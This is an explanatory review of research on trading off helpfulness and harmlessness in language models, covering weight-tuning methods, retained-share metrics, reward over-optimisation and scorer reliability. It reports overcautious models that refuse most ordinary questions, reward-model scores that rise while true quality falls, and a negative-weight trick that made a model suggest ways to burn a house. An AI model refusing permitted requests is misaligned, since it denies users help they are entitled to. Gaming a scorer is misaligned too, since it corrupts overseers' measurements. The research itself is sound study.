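In the example about burglars and locked doors, even the ideal solution responds unevenly to changes in the weight. When the weight rises in steps of 0.1, the largest movement along the curve is 1.8 times the smallest. Jiang and colleagues designed their method, SURF, to correct this. It trains models at evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between their scores, and moves the weights closer together where the scores change quickly. It then continues training and repeats the process.

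An experiment on Reddit summaries compared SURF with evenly spaced weights and with blending. The variation in the table is the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by their average, so a lower value means more even steps.

| Method | Hypervolume | Variation in step length | Longest step ÷ shortest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 0.75 | 1.69 | 161.20 |
| Evenly spaced weights | 3.76 | 0.65 | 5.89 |
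| SURF | 4.03 | 0.30 | 2.93 |

SURF roughly halved the unevenness for the same amount of training per weight. The figures are averages over ten batches of 64 prompts. One average, 2.93, has a standard deviation of 5.35, so a few batches must have been far less even than the rest. The variation in step length is steadier across batches, at 0.30 ± 0.17 compared with 0.65 ± 0.12. Both results come from a single pair of objectives that conflict only mildly.

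Even spacing doesn't guarantee good compromises. In a submarine game that trades off travel time against treasure, blending gave almost perfectly even steps, with a ratio of 1.04. But its compromises were well short of the best attainable, and its hypervolume was about 20% lower than SURF's.

The drift penalty also affects how evenly behaviour changes with the weight. In a study by He and colleagues, agents played a game in which a fisherman can either fish or gather wood, and were trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards. Across nine weights, the agents tended to concentrate on one activity instead of dividing their time in line with the weights, because the best strategy at a given weight is to always do whichever activity earns more weighted reward. Jiang and colleagues used the same game with a drift penalty that discouraged such extreme behaviour. With evenly spaced weights, the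 longest step between results at neighbouring weights was only 1.75 times the shortest.

Users can also give SURF a position on the curve instead of a weight, such as the point halfway between the two ends. A developer could do something similar for a finished model with an adjustable weight by measuring its curve once and relabelling the settings. The labels would still depend on the reward scales.

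### Direction, range and evenness

The best-supported result for helpfulness and harmlessness is that giving either one more weight raises its score. In He and colleagues' experiments, scores averaged over many prompts moved in the expected direction with nearly every change in weight, whether the weight was in the prompt or set the blend of specialist models. Gupta and colleagues found a similar response with a different family of models. The evidence for humour is also similar, except that the results for Rewards-in-Context and ordinary prompting were weaker.

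The range is much harder to predict, because it depends on the training set-up as well as the method. When Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three different learning rates, the lengths of both curves changed. MAESTRO's curve also didn't extend as far at the ends when they removed the objective descriptions from its prompt and left only the percentages. A developer can't assume a method will cover the same range on a new model as it did in the original paper.

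There is less evidence about whether behaviour changes evenly as the weight changes. Of the six studies, only Jiang and colleagues' measured this directly, and their language-model test was on summaries. Gupta and colleagues judged it from a plot of average scores, which can look smooth even when individual responses change abruptly. Suppose a model switches from a full answer to a refusal at a weight of 0.05 on a tenth of the prompts, at 0.15 on another tenth, and so on up to 0.95. If every switch changes the scores by the same amount, the averages will change in ten equal steps. But someone who repeats one question while raising the weight will get full answers until the model switches to refusing.

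## What happens to the objective that loses weight?

Giving harmlessness more weight gives helpfulness less, and experiments differ on how much helpfulness the model loses. In some, it lost almost none, while in others it refused most requests. Part of the difference comes from how researchers define keeping an objective.

### Three ways of keeping an objective

The simplest test is whether the model still scores at least as high as the starting model on the objective that lost weight. A more demanding one is how much it keeps of what a specialist gained:

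retained share = (model's score − starting score) ÷ (specialist's score − starting score)

A developer may instead care only whether the score stays above a fixed floor, such as the lowest helpfulness that users will accept.

The example about burglars and locked doors shows how these tests can disagree. The starting model averages 0.33 for helpfulness there, and the ideal helpfulness specialist averages 1.88. Suppose the developer sets the floor at 0. The ideal solution then does as follows:

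| Harmlessness weight | Helpfulness | At or above the starting model? | Retained share | Above the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | yes | 29% | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | yes | 3% | yes |
| 0.65 | 0.12 | no | −14% | yes |
| 0.8 | −0.78 | no | −72% | no |

At a harmlessness weight of 0.6, the model is still as helpful as the starting model but keeps almost none of the helpfulness the specialist gained. At 0.65, it is less helpful than before training but still clears the floor. Even perfect training retains only 29% of that gain at equal weights, because the cautious answer is less helpful than the full one. A low share therefore doesn't necessarily mean the training went wrong.

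Stretching the scorer's scale or adding a constant to every score doesn't change the retained share, whereas adding a constant changes what a floor of 0 means. But the retained share depends on the specialist, and a poorly trained specialist makes every other model appear to have retained a lot.

### What specialists lose

A specialist model is trained for one objective, with no weight on the other, so it shows how far performance on the other can fall. In 2024, Shi and colleagues trained specialists from Llama 2 and scored them on 2,000 of Anthropic's prompts. The helpfulness specialist averaged 1.91 for helpfulness and −1.15 for harmlessness. The harmlessness specialist averaged −0.83 for helpfulness and 1.62 for harmlessness.

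Giving helpfulness a small weight recovered little of the difference in helpfulness scores between the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists. When the researchers combined these two with a humour specialist, using weights of 0.1 for helpfulness, 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.1 for humour, multi-objective decoding scored −0.65 for helpfulness. That is only 7% of the way from the harmlessness specialist's score to the helpfulness specialist's.

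Calculating a retained share also requires the starting model's scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report these in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* for a version of Mistral 7B already trained to follow instructions. They trained it further on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the group behind BeaverTails, and tested it on that dataset's prompts and Anthropic's. The table adds the retained shares, calculated from their average scores.

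| Prompts | Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness retained | Harmlessness retained | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness specialist | 9.52 | −11.77 | 100% | −120% | 61% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness specialist | −7.21 | 13.05 | −133% | 100% | 0.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 72% | 54% | 16% |
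| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 37% | 0.4% | 32% |
| Anthropic's | Starting model | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic's | Helpfulness specialist | 9.44 | −5.02 | 100% | −131% | 49% |
| Anthropic's | Harmlessness specialist | −2.53 | 13.07 | −224% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's | GAPO | 12.56 | 9.82 | 185% | 58% | 11% |
| Anthropic's | Safe RLHF | 7.62 | 5.70 | 51% | 6% | 24% |

The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists both ended up far below the starting model on the objective they ignored. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness specialist lost a third more helpfulness than the helpfulness specialist gained. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the harmlessness specialist refusing to answer most prompts.

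The loss of helpfulness extends beyond dangerous requests. For Anthropic's data, the researchers scored helpfulness only on the 6,240 prompts meant for testing it, where a refusal would make few users safer. The harmlessness specialist's score still fell from 5.75 to −2.53.

GAPO, which Li and colleagues propose, lost much less. At each training step, it works out which change to the parameters would most improve each objective, rescales the two changes to the same size and combines them into one that improves both. It repeats this until no such combination exists. In the version shown here, the user doesn't set a weight. A weakness of the retained share is that it depends on how well the specialist does. GAPO scored 185% on Anthropic's prompts, but the helpfulness specialist had trained on the other dataset and did only moderately well on them.

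The researchers also built a weighted version, which adds the rescaled changes together in proportions the user chooses. It gave better compromises than ordinary weighted training in most cases at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse results at 0.2 and 0.8.

Multi-objective decoding also accepts negative weights, which Shi and colleagues tried with specialists trained on BeaverTails data. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model scored −8.26 for harmlessness. With helpfulness at 5 and harmlessness at −4, it scored −14.88, while its helpfulness score rose only from 7.28 to 7.49. The combined model then recommended ways to set fire to a house. Anyone who has both specialists can therefore make the combined model more dangerous by giving the harmlessness specialist a negative weight.

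### Losing helpfulness to broken text

Repetitive or nearly empty responses can lower a model's helpfulness score, as refusals can. *ParetoHqD* counted how often models produced such responses. It marked a response as collapsed if it had fewer than five words, or if any phrase of up to four words appeared more than three times. One of its examples is "Sure, here it is:" with nothing after it. The rates below are averages over all the weights tested.

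| Model | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, before any tuning | 18.6% |
| Supervised training on the whole dataset | 35.7% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 49.7% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 41.9% |
| One training run per weight | 35.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.3% |
| MODPO (a variant of DPO with weights) | 14.0% |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% |

Taken literally, the rule would also flag an ordinary paragraph that uses "the" four times, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for counting unreadable responses.

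The researchers blame weighted sums, which they think teach a model conflicting patterns, but their own results point more towards the training data. Plain supervised training on the whole dataset already gave a rate of 35.7%, about the same as training separately for each weight and higher than Rewarded Soups. With only 100 training examples per weight, the rate fell to 6.7% when the researchers chose the examples by weighted sum and 6.1% when they used their own selection rule, so nearly all of the drop came from using a small, carefully chosen dataset.

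The averages also can't show whether collapse gets worse as an objective loses weight. The researchers would have to report the rate at each weight to show that.

### Experiments that found small losses

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports a minimal trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used DPO to train four models from the same starting point: helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. The unhelpful and harmful models learned from the same comparisons as their counterparts, but with the labels swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector, and subtracting the harmful model's from the harmless model's gives a harmlessness vector. The researchers then multiplied each vector by a coefficient and added both to the starting model.

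With both coefficients at 1, the helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 0.25 to 1.39 and its harmlessness score rose from −2.27 to 3.59. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each score changed smoothly as its own coefficient varied between −1 and 1, with little loss in the other score.

They attribute this to the two vectors pointing partly the same way. The cosine similarity between them was 0.34 to 0.40 on the three models tested, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it measures parameters rather than behaviour. The researchers did find mild trade-offs when they looked more closely at coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5. Adding a third vector, for psychological counselling, lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91.

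Chen and colleagues also found that changing the weight can alter an answer's tone more than its substance, as in the advice about the kicked classmate, though that example comes from a single harmless prompt. When asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model refused at harmlessness weights of both 0.5 and 0.8, but it offered to write a romantic scene instead only at 0.5.

Their training method, RACO, tries to protect the objective with less weight. It starts from the change given by the weighted sum, then adjusts it to help whichever objective would otherwise do worst. The weights cap the adjustment so that an objective with little weight can't dominate. The researchers illustrate this with a tiny problem in which two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, always conflict. Lower loss is better.

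| Training for 100 steps | Loss on the objective weighted 0.05 | Loss on the objective weighted 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| Adjustment without the cap | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 |

RACO roughly halved the damage to the minor objective but made somewhat less progress on the main one. It still left the minor objective worse off than before training, though no method could make this much progress on the main objective without doing so.

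### Why the results differ

The range of weights accounts for part of the difference. Specialists have weights of 0 and 1, whereas Chen and colleagues tested weights from 0.2 to 0.8. In the example about locked doors, a third of the total fall in helpfulness happens outside that range.

Liang and colleagues use coefficients that needn't sum to 1, so a user can raise the weight on harmlessness without lowering the weight on helpfulness. They show that a model can improve on both objectives at once when neither loses weight. This is much weaker evidence of what happens to helpfulness when its weight falls to 0.2.

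The starting model also affects the scores. A model that begins with low scores on both objectives has room to improve on both, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama began at −2.27 for harmlessness. Liang and colleagues' tests of Rewarded Soups give a cleaner comparison because they used the same data, scorers and equal weights each time. The blend averaged 1.81 for helpfulness when the starting model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama and −1.81 when it was Mistral 7B.

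Prompts explain the result about the kicked classmate but not the gap between Li and colleagues' specialists and Liang and colleagues' vectors, because both groups tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. The two groups used different versions of the scorers, though, so a one-point loss may not mean the same thing in both studies. How often the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers agree also matters.

The training algorithm may matter more than any of these. Liang and colleagues rebuilt their vectors with PPO instead of DPO, then checked how often the models refused ordinary questions.

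| Starting model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | DPO | 1.39 | 3.59 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | PPO | 1.89 | 5.48 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 1.34 | 2.47 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 0.32 | 3.11 | 0.83 |

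### Losses that the averages hide

PPO raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of both Llama models, but the models it produced were about 70% likely to refuse a plain factual question. A plot of the two scores would not show these refusals, so PPO would look like the better method in every respect.

The two tests used different prompts, which partly explains the result. The scores come from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many requests are dangerous and a refusal is often right. The refusal rates come from TruthfulQA, whose questions almost any assistant should answer. GPT-4o estimated how likely each response was to be a refusal, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is still odd that models that refused so often scored well for helpfulness, and the scorer may have rewarded needless refusals.

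Average harmlessness can also improve while harmful responses become more common. In Li and colleagues' test of Safe RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, average harmlessness rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.83, while the share of harmful responses rose from 30.8% to 31.7%. The harmless responses must have scored as safer than before, which made up for there being fewer of them.

Behavioural tests avoid this by counting what the model does. An over-refusal test measures how often the model refuses requests that sound dangerous but aren't, like the question about killing a Python process. XSTest and OR-Bench are two well-known collections of such requests. TruthfulQA's questions mostly don't sound dangerous, so a model that refuses 10% of them would probably refuse a larger share of XSTest's. A harmful-compliance test measures how often the model helps with requests it should turn down.

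Helpfulness and harmlessness need separate test prompts, because the most helpful answer to a request for help with a crime is a harmful one. Li and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations of Safe RLHF judged both on the same red-teaming prompts. They instead gave GPT-4o 129 prompts chosen to avoid harmful topics for the helpfulness comparison and 83 red-teaming prompts for the harmlessness comparison. GAPO did better than Safe RLHF and came close to the specialists.

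A model can fail at both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) shows responses from a model trained on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data. The model refused to write a piece of code and also produced harmful content when asked. On a trade-off curve, which shows only average scores, a model with both failures could look like a reasonable compromise.

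Zhang and colleagues' method, BFPO, has no adjustable weight. It ranks responses in a fixed order from best to worst: helpful and safe, unhelpful but safe, harmful and unhelpful, and harmful but helpful. They report that it made open models 15% more harmless without making them less helpful.

Liang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they rewrote BFPO's training objective in DPO's form and compared it with other methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Their simple "Safe-first DPO" method considers helpfulness only when both responses are safe.

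| Method | Refusal of ordinary questions | Harmlessness out of 10, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| BFPO | 0.07 | 5.9 |
| Safe-first DPO | 0.07 | 6.5 |
| Preference vectors | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.19 | 8.6 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.21 | 8.4 |

Someone who ran only the refusal test would choose BFPO or safe-first DPO, and someone who looked only at harmlessness would choose Rewarded Soups. Preference vectors look like the best compromise, and student volunteers who compared responses to only 100 sampled questions partly agreed. They preferred the vector model's responses in 78% of comparisons for helpfulness and 52% for harmlessness, against 38% and 59% for Rewarded Soups.

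Even the vector model sometimes refused too much. When asked how to design realistic escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store, the starting model suggested ways for the player to slip past the staff. With both vectors added, the model replied that nobody can design a game involving "any form of cruel behaviour". That reply would be useless to a game designer, though the prompt may have been a disguised request for advice on robbery.

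These experiments don't show how the two kinds of failure change with the weight. Liang and colleagues measured refusals with both coefficients at 1. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge responses at three weights, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, it preferred RACO's responses to those of two rival methods on all four models tested, in 53% to 77% of comparisons. But each comparison was between methods at the same weight, so the results don't show how the number of harmful answers changed as harmlessness lost weight. The researchers print the responses to one hostile prompt, in which a user planned to break someone's bike brakes. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, one rival method's response called this a great plan, while RACO's response told the user not to do it.

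The example about locked doors suggests why both tests are worth running at several weights. Raising the harmlessness weight to 0.5 mainly removes full answers, and raising it further mainly adds refusals. A developer who counted full answers and refusals would probably stop near 0.5, but that stopping point is hard to identify from average scores alone.

### Setting a floor instead of a weight

A weight fixes how much one objective counts against another and leaves the result open. A constraint does the reverse. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, maximises helpfulness on condition that average harm stays below a limit. It measures harm with a cost model, which learns to score harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below 0. At each stage of training, the model tries to raise

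helpfulness − λ × cost − β × drift

The constraint works as a weight, λ (lambda), that training adjusts automatically. λ rises while average cost is above the limit and falls towards zero once average cost is below it. When λ is 4, harm counts four times as much as helpfulness, the same ratio as a harmlessness weight of 0.8 and a helpfulness weight of 0.2.

Average harmlessness met the floor in both groups' experiments. Harmlessness here is the negative of the cost, so the usual floor is 0. Li and colleagues measured average harmlessness of 1.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 5.70 on Anthropic's prompts, which were not used in training. Liang and colleagues measured 5.04, 5.44 and 1.69 on their three models.

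The floor didn't prevent harmful responses, though. In Li and colleagues' tests, 32% of the responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and 24% of those to Anthropic's prompts were harmful. A floor doesn't reward further improvement once a model is above it. Li and colleagues suspect that their starting model was already so close to meeting the condition that λ fell quickly and training then almost ignored harm.

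Safe RLHF's constraint on harmlessness doesn't protect helpfulness either. Liang and colleagues also applied Safe RLHF to a version of Mistral 7B that had different instruction training. Its helpfulness averaged −3.69, the lowest of the five methods they compared, and GPT-4o gave it 3.4 out of 10. So the same constraint left one Mistral model about as harmful as before and made another very unhelpful. On the Llama models, harmlessness rose far above the floor, perhaps because λ was slow to fall or because the limit was stricter than 0. Either one gives up some helpfulness for more safety than the usual floor requires.

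Much of the trouble comes from setting the limit on average harmlessness instead of on each answer. In the locked-doors example, a model that maximises helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness at or above 0 gives the full answer 33% of the time and the cautious one 66% of the time, because the cautious answers raise the average enough to offset the dangerous full ones.

Instead of giving harmlessness more weight, a developer could limit how often the model gives the full, harmful answer. If the limit is 1%, the ideal solution gives the cautious answer 99% of the time and almost never refuses. To get full answers down to 1% with a weight, the developer would have to set harmlessness at about 0.74, and the model would then refuse 48% of the time. This happens because the weight still rewards extra harmlessness after the response is safe enough, and a refusal scores higher than a cautious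 answer. A limit doesn't reward harmlessness beyond that point, but it works only if the cost model correctly distinguishes cautious answers from harmful ones.

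## Do the scores measure helpfulness and harmlessness?

The usefulness of a weight or a limit on harm depends on how accurately the scorer measures helpfulness and harmlessness. For their main results, Lee and colleagues measured MAESTRO's trade-off curve with the same two reward models that had supplied the training scores. Most published curves are circular in this way. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the scores will tend to rise whether or not the responses become more helpful or less harmful.

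Comparing papers doesn't necessarily show whether the scores measure helpfulness and harmlessness. Tan and colleagues trained and tested a rival method with the same pair of public reward models, both built on GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019. If these reward models share a blind spot, both papers' results will reflect it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on one smaller model's scores, and tracked those scores and the gold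 model's scores as the language model moved away from its starting point.

The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the gold score with

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the drift, and a and b depend on the set-up. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the drift is about 20, and is back to its starting value when the drift reaches about 148. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to a drift of about 106 and raises it to 3.1.

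Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A drift penalty worked much like stopping training early. The model didn't drift as far, but its gold score at a given amount of drift didn't improve. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold scorer is itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out the ways human labels can be wrong. For example, people may choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted.

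One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the tuned model's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank, especially when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round, but most versions improved little after the third round and a small amount remained after the fourth. Lee and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout training, so their models didn't have this protection.

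### What this does to a trade-off curve

Even random errors in the reward models can make a curve look longer than it is. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and that all of these vary normally across the starting model's responses. Let true quality have a variance of 1 on each objective and each error a variance of 0.5, with a correlation of −0.6 between true helpfulness and true harmlessness. If β is 1, the ideal solution gives these averages, measured from the starting model's:

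| Harmlessness weight | Harmlessness on the training scorer | True harmlessness | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The overstatement in each score is the weight on its reward model times the variance of that model's error, divided by β. Each score is therefore overstated most when its reward model has all the weight, which makes the curve appear about 31% longer on each axis than it is.

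In this example, true harmlessness still rises every time its weight increases. Gao and colleagues show that random errors of this kind can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

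Such faults are probably worst at the ends of a trade-off curve. With equal weights, a needless refusal may gain harmlessness points but will lose helpfulness points, so the helpfulness reward model partly corrects the harmlessness one. If all the weight is on harmlessness, the lost helpfulness points don't count. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues' experiments used only one reward model at a time.

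### Grading the same responses again

Lee and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the scorers. They regraded the responses that every method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, using one held-out reward model for each objective. Because the responses were unchanged, any change in the curves had to come from the scorers.

MAESTRO still had the outermost curve on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's prompts. The curve for Rewards-in-Context, which learns to produce responses with requested scores, fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the particular reward models instead of the qualities they were supposed to measure. The method learns directly from the reward models' scores, so a response mistakenly given a high harmlessness score becomes an example of how to be harmless.

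That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since reinforcement learning also rewards mistaken high scores. Rewards-in-Context could also have done badly with the new scorers because its responses contained repetitive or confused text, as *ParetoHqD* found. On BeaverTails, it already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods under the training scorers, so the new scorers didn't overturn a good result there. Its poor results contrast more sharply with the experiments of He and colleagues, who graded with reward models and found it second of four methods for harmlessness and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 9.26 against 8.91 for Rewarded Soups.

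The re-scoring is good evidence that MAESTRO's lead isn't due only to the scorers used in training. But Lee and colleagues used only one held-out scorer per objective and plotted the results without recalculating the hypervolumes or weighted returns, so the size of the remaining lead is uncertain.

### What happened with the question about yogurt

The re-scoring also exposed the refusals of harmless questions, such as the one about yogurt. On Anthropic's prompts, every method produced such refusals at weights that favour harmlessness. The same refusal could get a positive harmlessness score from the training reward model and a negative one from the held-out scorer. The training reward model had learned harmlessness from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, which would rarely have included a case where refusing was the worse choice.

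Suppose, for example, that half the prompts are dangerous and half are innocent. Both scorers give 2 points for refusing a dangerous request and 1 point for answering an innocent question. For refusing an innocent question, the training scorer gives 2 points and the held-out scorer gives −2. With equal weights, the model refuses only the dangerous requests. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses everything. Between these two points on the curve, the average score rises from 1.5 to 2 with the training scorer but falls from 1.5 to 0 with the held-out scorer.

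| Prompts | Scorer | Average harmlessness, equal weights | Average harmlessness, all weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% dangerous | Training | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% dangerous | Held-out | 1.5 | 0 |
| 95% dangerous | Training | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| 95% dangerous | Held-out | 1.95 | 1.8 |

On the evenly mixed prompts, the training scorer rates the model as less helpful but more harmless, which is the normal trade-off. On the held-out scorer, the model becomes both less helpful and less harmless, so the curve bends back. Lee and colleagues saw this bend in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's curve on Anthropic's prompts.

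A rank correlation between the harmlessness weight and held-out harmlessness would reveal the problem, because the correlation would fall below 1. Hypervolume would not, because the points on the bent-back part of the curve are dominated and add no area. A researcher who removes dominated points before plotting would not see the problem in the plot either.

The bottom rows of the table may explain why BeaverTails was less affected. Lee and colleagues describe its prompts as genuinely harmful, so refusing is usually right, which leaves little room for the two scorers to differ. They therefore treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison between methods. That seems reasonable, although the question about animals to hunt for fun shows that refusing isn't always the best response there either. The training reward model has the same flaw on BeaverTails, but the prompts seldom expose it.

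Tan and colleagues give what may be another example. When a user asked whether flight attendants need special training, their model gave a relevant answer at five weights from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.9, it said it didn't understand the question. They call this number the helpfulness weight, but it may be the harmlessness weight, because the example's caption lists harmlessness first and one would expect a non-answer from a high harmlessness weight.

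### Choosing a second scorer

When two scorers disagree about the yogurt response, anyone can read it and see which scorer is right. An evaluator with thousands of responses can't practically read them all, so they need another reason to trust the second scorer.

A reward model's good result on a standard test is weak evidence that its scores measure helpfulness or harmlessness. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of the labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies for it. More accurate reward models generally produced better language models, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.61 under reinforcement learning, but reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The study tested reward models as training signals, not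 as graders, but a grader also has to judge responses from heavily tuned models, which may differ greatly from those in a standard test.

A held-out scorer can also share the training scorer's errors, especially if both were trained on the same comparisons. In the earlier example with random errors, a second scorer with exactly the same errors would produce the same inflated curve.

Checking a scorer on the tuned model's own responses has a less obvious problem, which Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, work out for tasks where a response must meet two conditions to succeed. They consider a scorer for the first condition and ask how often it ranks a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. Even for a perfect scorer, the answer is

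1 − q ÷ 2

where q is the share of failed responses that already meet the first condition. As a model masters that condition, q approaches 1 and the perfect scorer's result approaches 0.5, which is no better than chance.

In one experiment, a model learned to put its answers to school mathematics problems in the required format. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 42% to 98%. The format scorer's result fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though the scorer could still recognise badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

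The paper doesn't test helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same calculation applies if a good response must be both. If a model refuses so readily that 90% of its bad responses are unhelpful but harmless, a perfect harmlessness scorer would get 0.55, and a less accurate one that also partly measured helpfulness could beat it. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing the scorer on examples of the failure it is meant to detect. For harmlessness, this means keeping a set of harmful responses even after the model has stopped writing them.

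### Using another language model as the judge

Tan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model that had no part in the training, to grade responses to 500 of Anthropic's prompts. Each response received separate scores from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), lets one objective get worse for a while during training if the others improve enough. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models, with equal weights for every method except the specialists.

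| Model | Helpfulness, judge | Harmlessness, judge | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

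The paper appears to have swapped the specialists' labels, so the table identifies them by their scores.

PLC has the highest average score across the two objectives whether the scores come from the judge or the reward models, but the order below it changes. The helpfulness specialist ranks second on the judge's scores and fifth on the reward models' scores.

The scorers mostly agree that the helpfulness specialist is much more helpful than the harmlessness specialist, but they differ on harmlessness. The reward model's harmlessness scores for the two specialists are 2.35 points apart, a wide gap given that individual responses have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The judge's scores are only 0.24 points apart on a ten-point scale, which could be chance with 500 prompts.

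The judge's instructions help to explain this. The judge is told to keep the top marks for responses that refuse harmful requests without lecturing or offer a safe alternative, and to give only 6 to 8 to a model that refuses a safe question. The harmlessness specialist would lose marks for needless refusals and the helpfulness specialist for harmful answers. The helpfulness specialist's marks also vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.78 compared with 1.66 for the harmlessness specialist, which fits a mix of very good and some very bad marks.

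These instructions would catch the yogurt problem, but they would also make the harmlessness score partly measure helpfulness, so a trade-off between the two will look milder than it is. An evaluator could avoid this by asking for separate scores for harm done and for needless refusal.

A judge can also be biased, for example by favouring whichever response comes first, a bias that Gupta and colleagues guarded against. Tan and colleagues used the judge only at equal weights, so we can't tell from its scores whether their model's behaviour changes with the weights or how it performs at the ends of the curve.

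Reading the responses is still worthwhile. PLC had the best average on both kinds of scorer, but when a user asked whether to skip paying a ticket, its response began with "Yes" and called ticket costs a form of unfair taxation, then recommended paying all fees required by law. Few people would agree with the paper that its model's advice in such cases is constructive.

### Counting refusals

A refusal classifier labels each response as a refusal or an answer. This is simpler than judging harm, and the number of refusals is easy to interpret. The classifier would have caught the yogurt problem if the evaluator had included innocent questions. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a check of this kind identified models that refused most ordinary questions despite high helpfulness scores.

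A refusal count needs prompts already sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer, because otherwise a rise in refusals could be good or bad. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the remaining answers, and a classifier that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will miss other ways of not answering. For example, Tan and colleagues' harmlessness specialist responded to the question about the ticket with "What do you mean?", which is no more useful than a refusal but contains no such phrase.

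### Asking people

He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would give stronger evidence than their reward models. They say they used reward models because this is standard practice and because the models learn from people's choices. Liang and colleagues asked student volunteers to compare responses from different methods, but not responses from the same model at different weights.

People don't need to rate the whole curve, which would be expensive because it can involve tens of thousands of responses for each method. An evaluator could take 300 prompts, half of them innocent, and show people the same model's responses at harmlessness weights of 0.2 and 0.8 without saying which is which. For each pair, people would say which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, with ties allowed. If one person judged each pair, the margin of error would be at most about 6 percentage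 points. A third set of responses, at a weight of 1, would show whether the end of the curve bends back.

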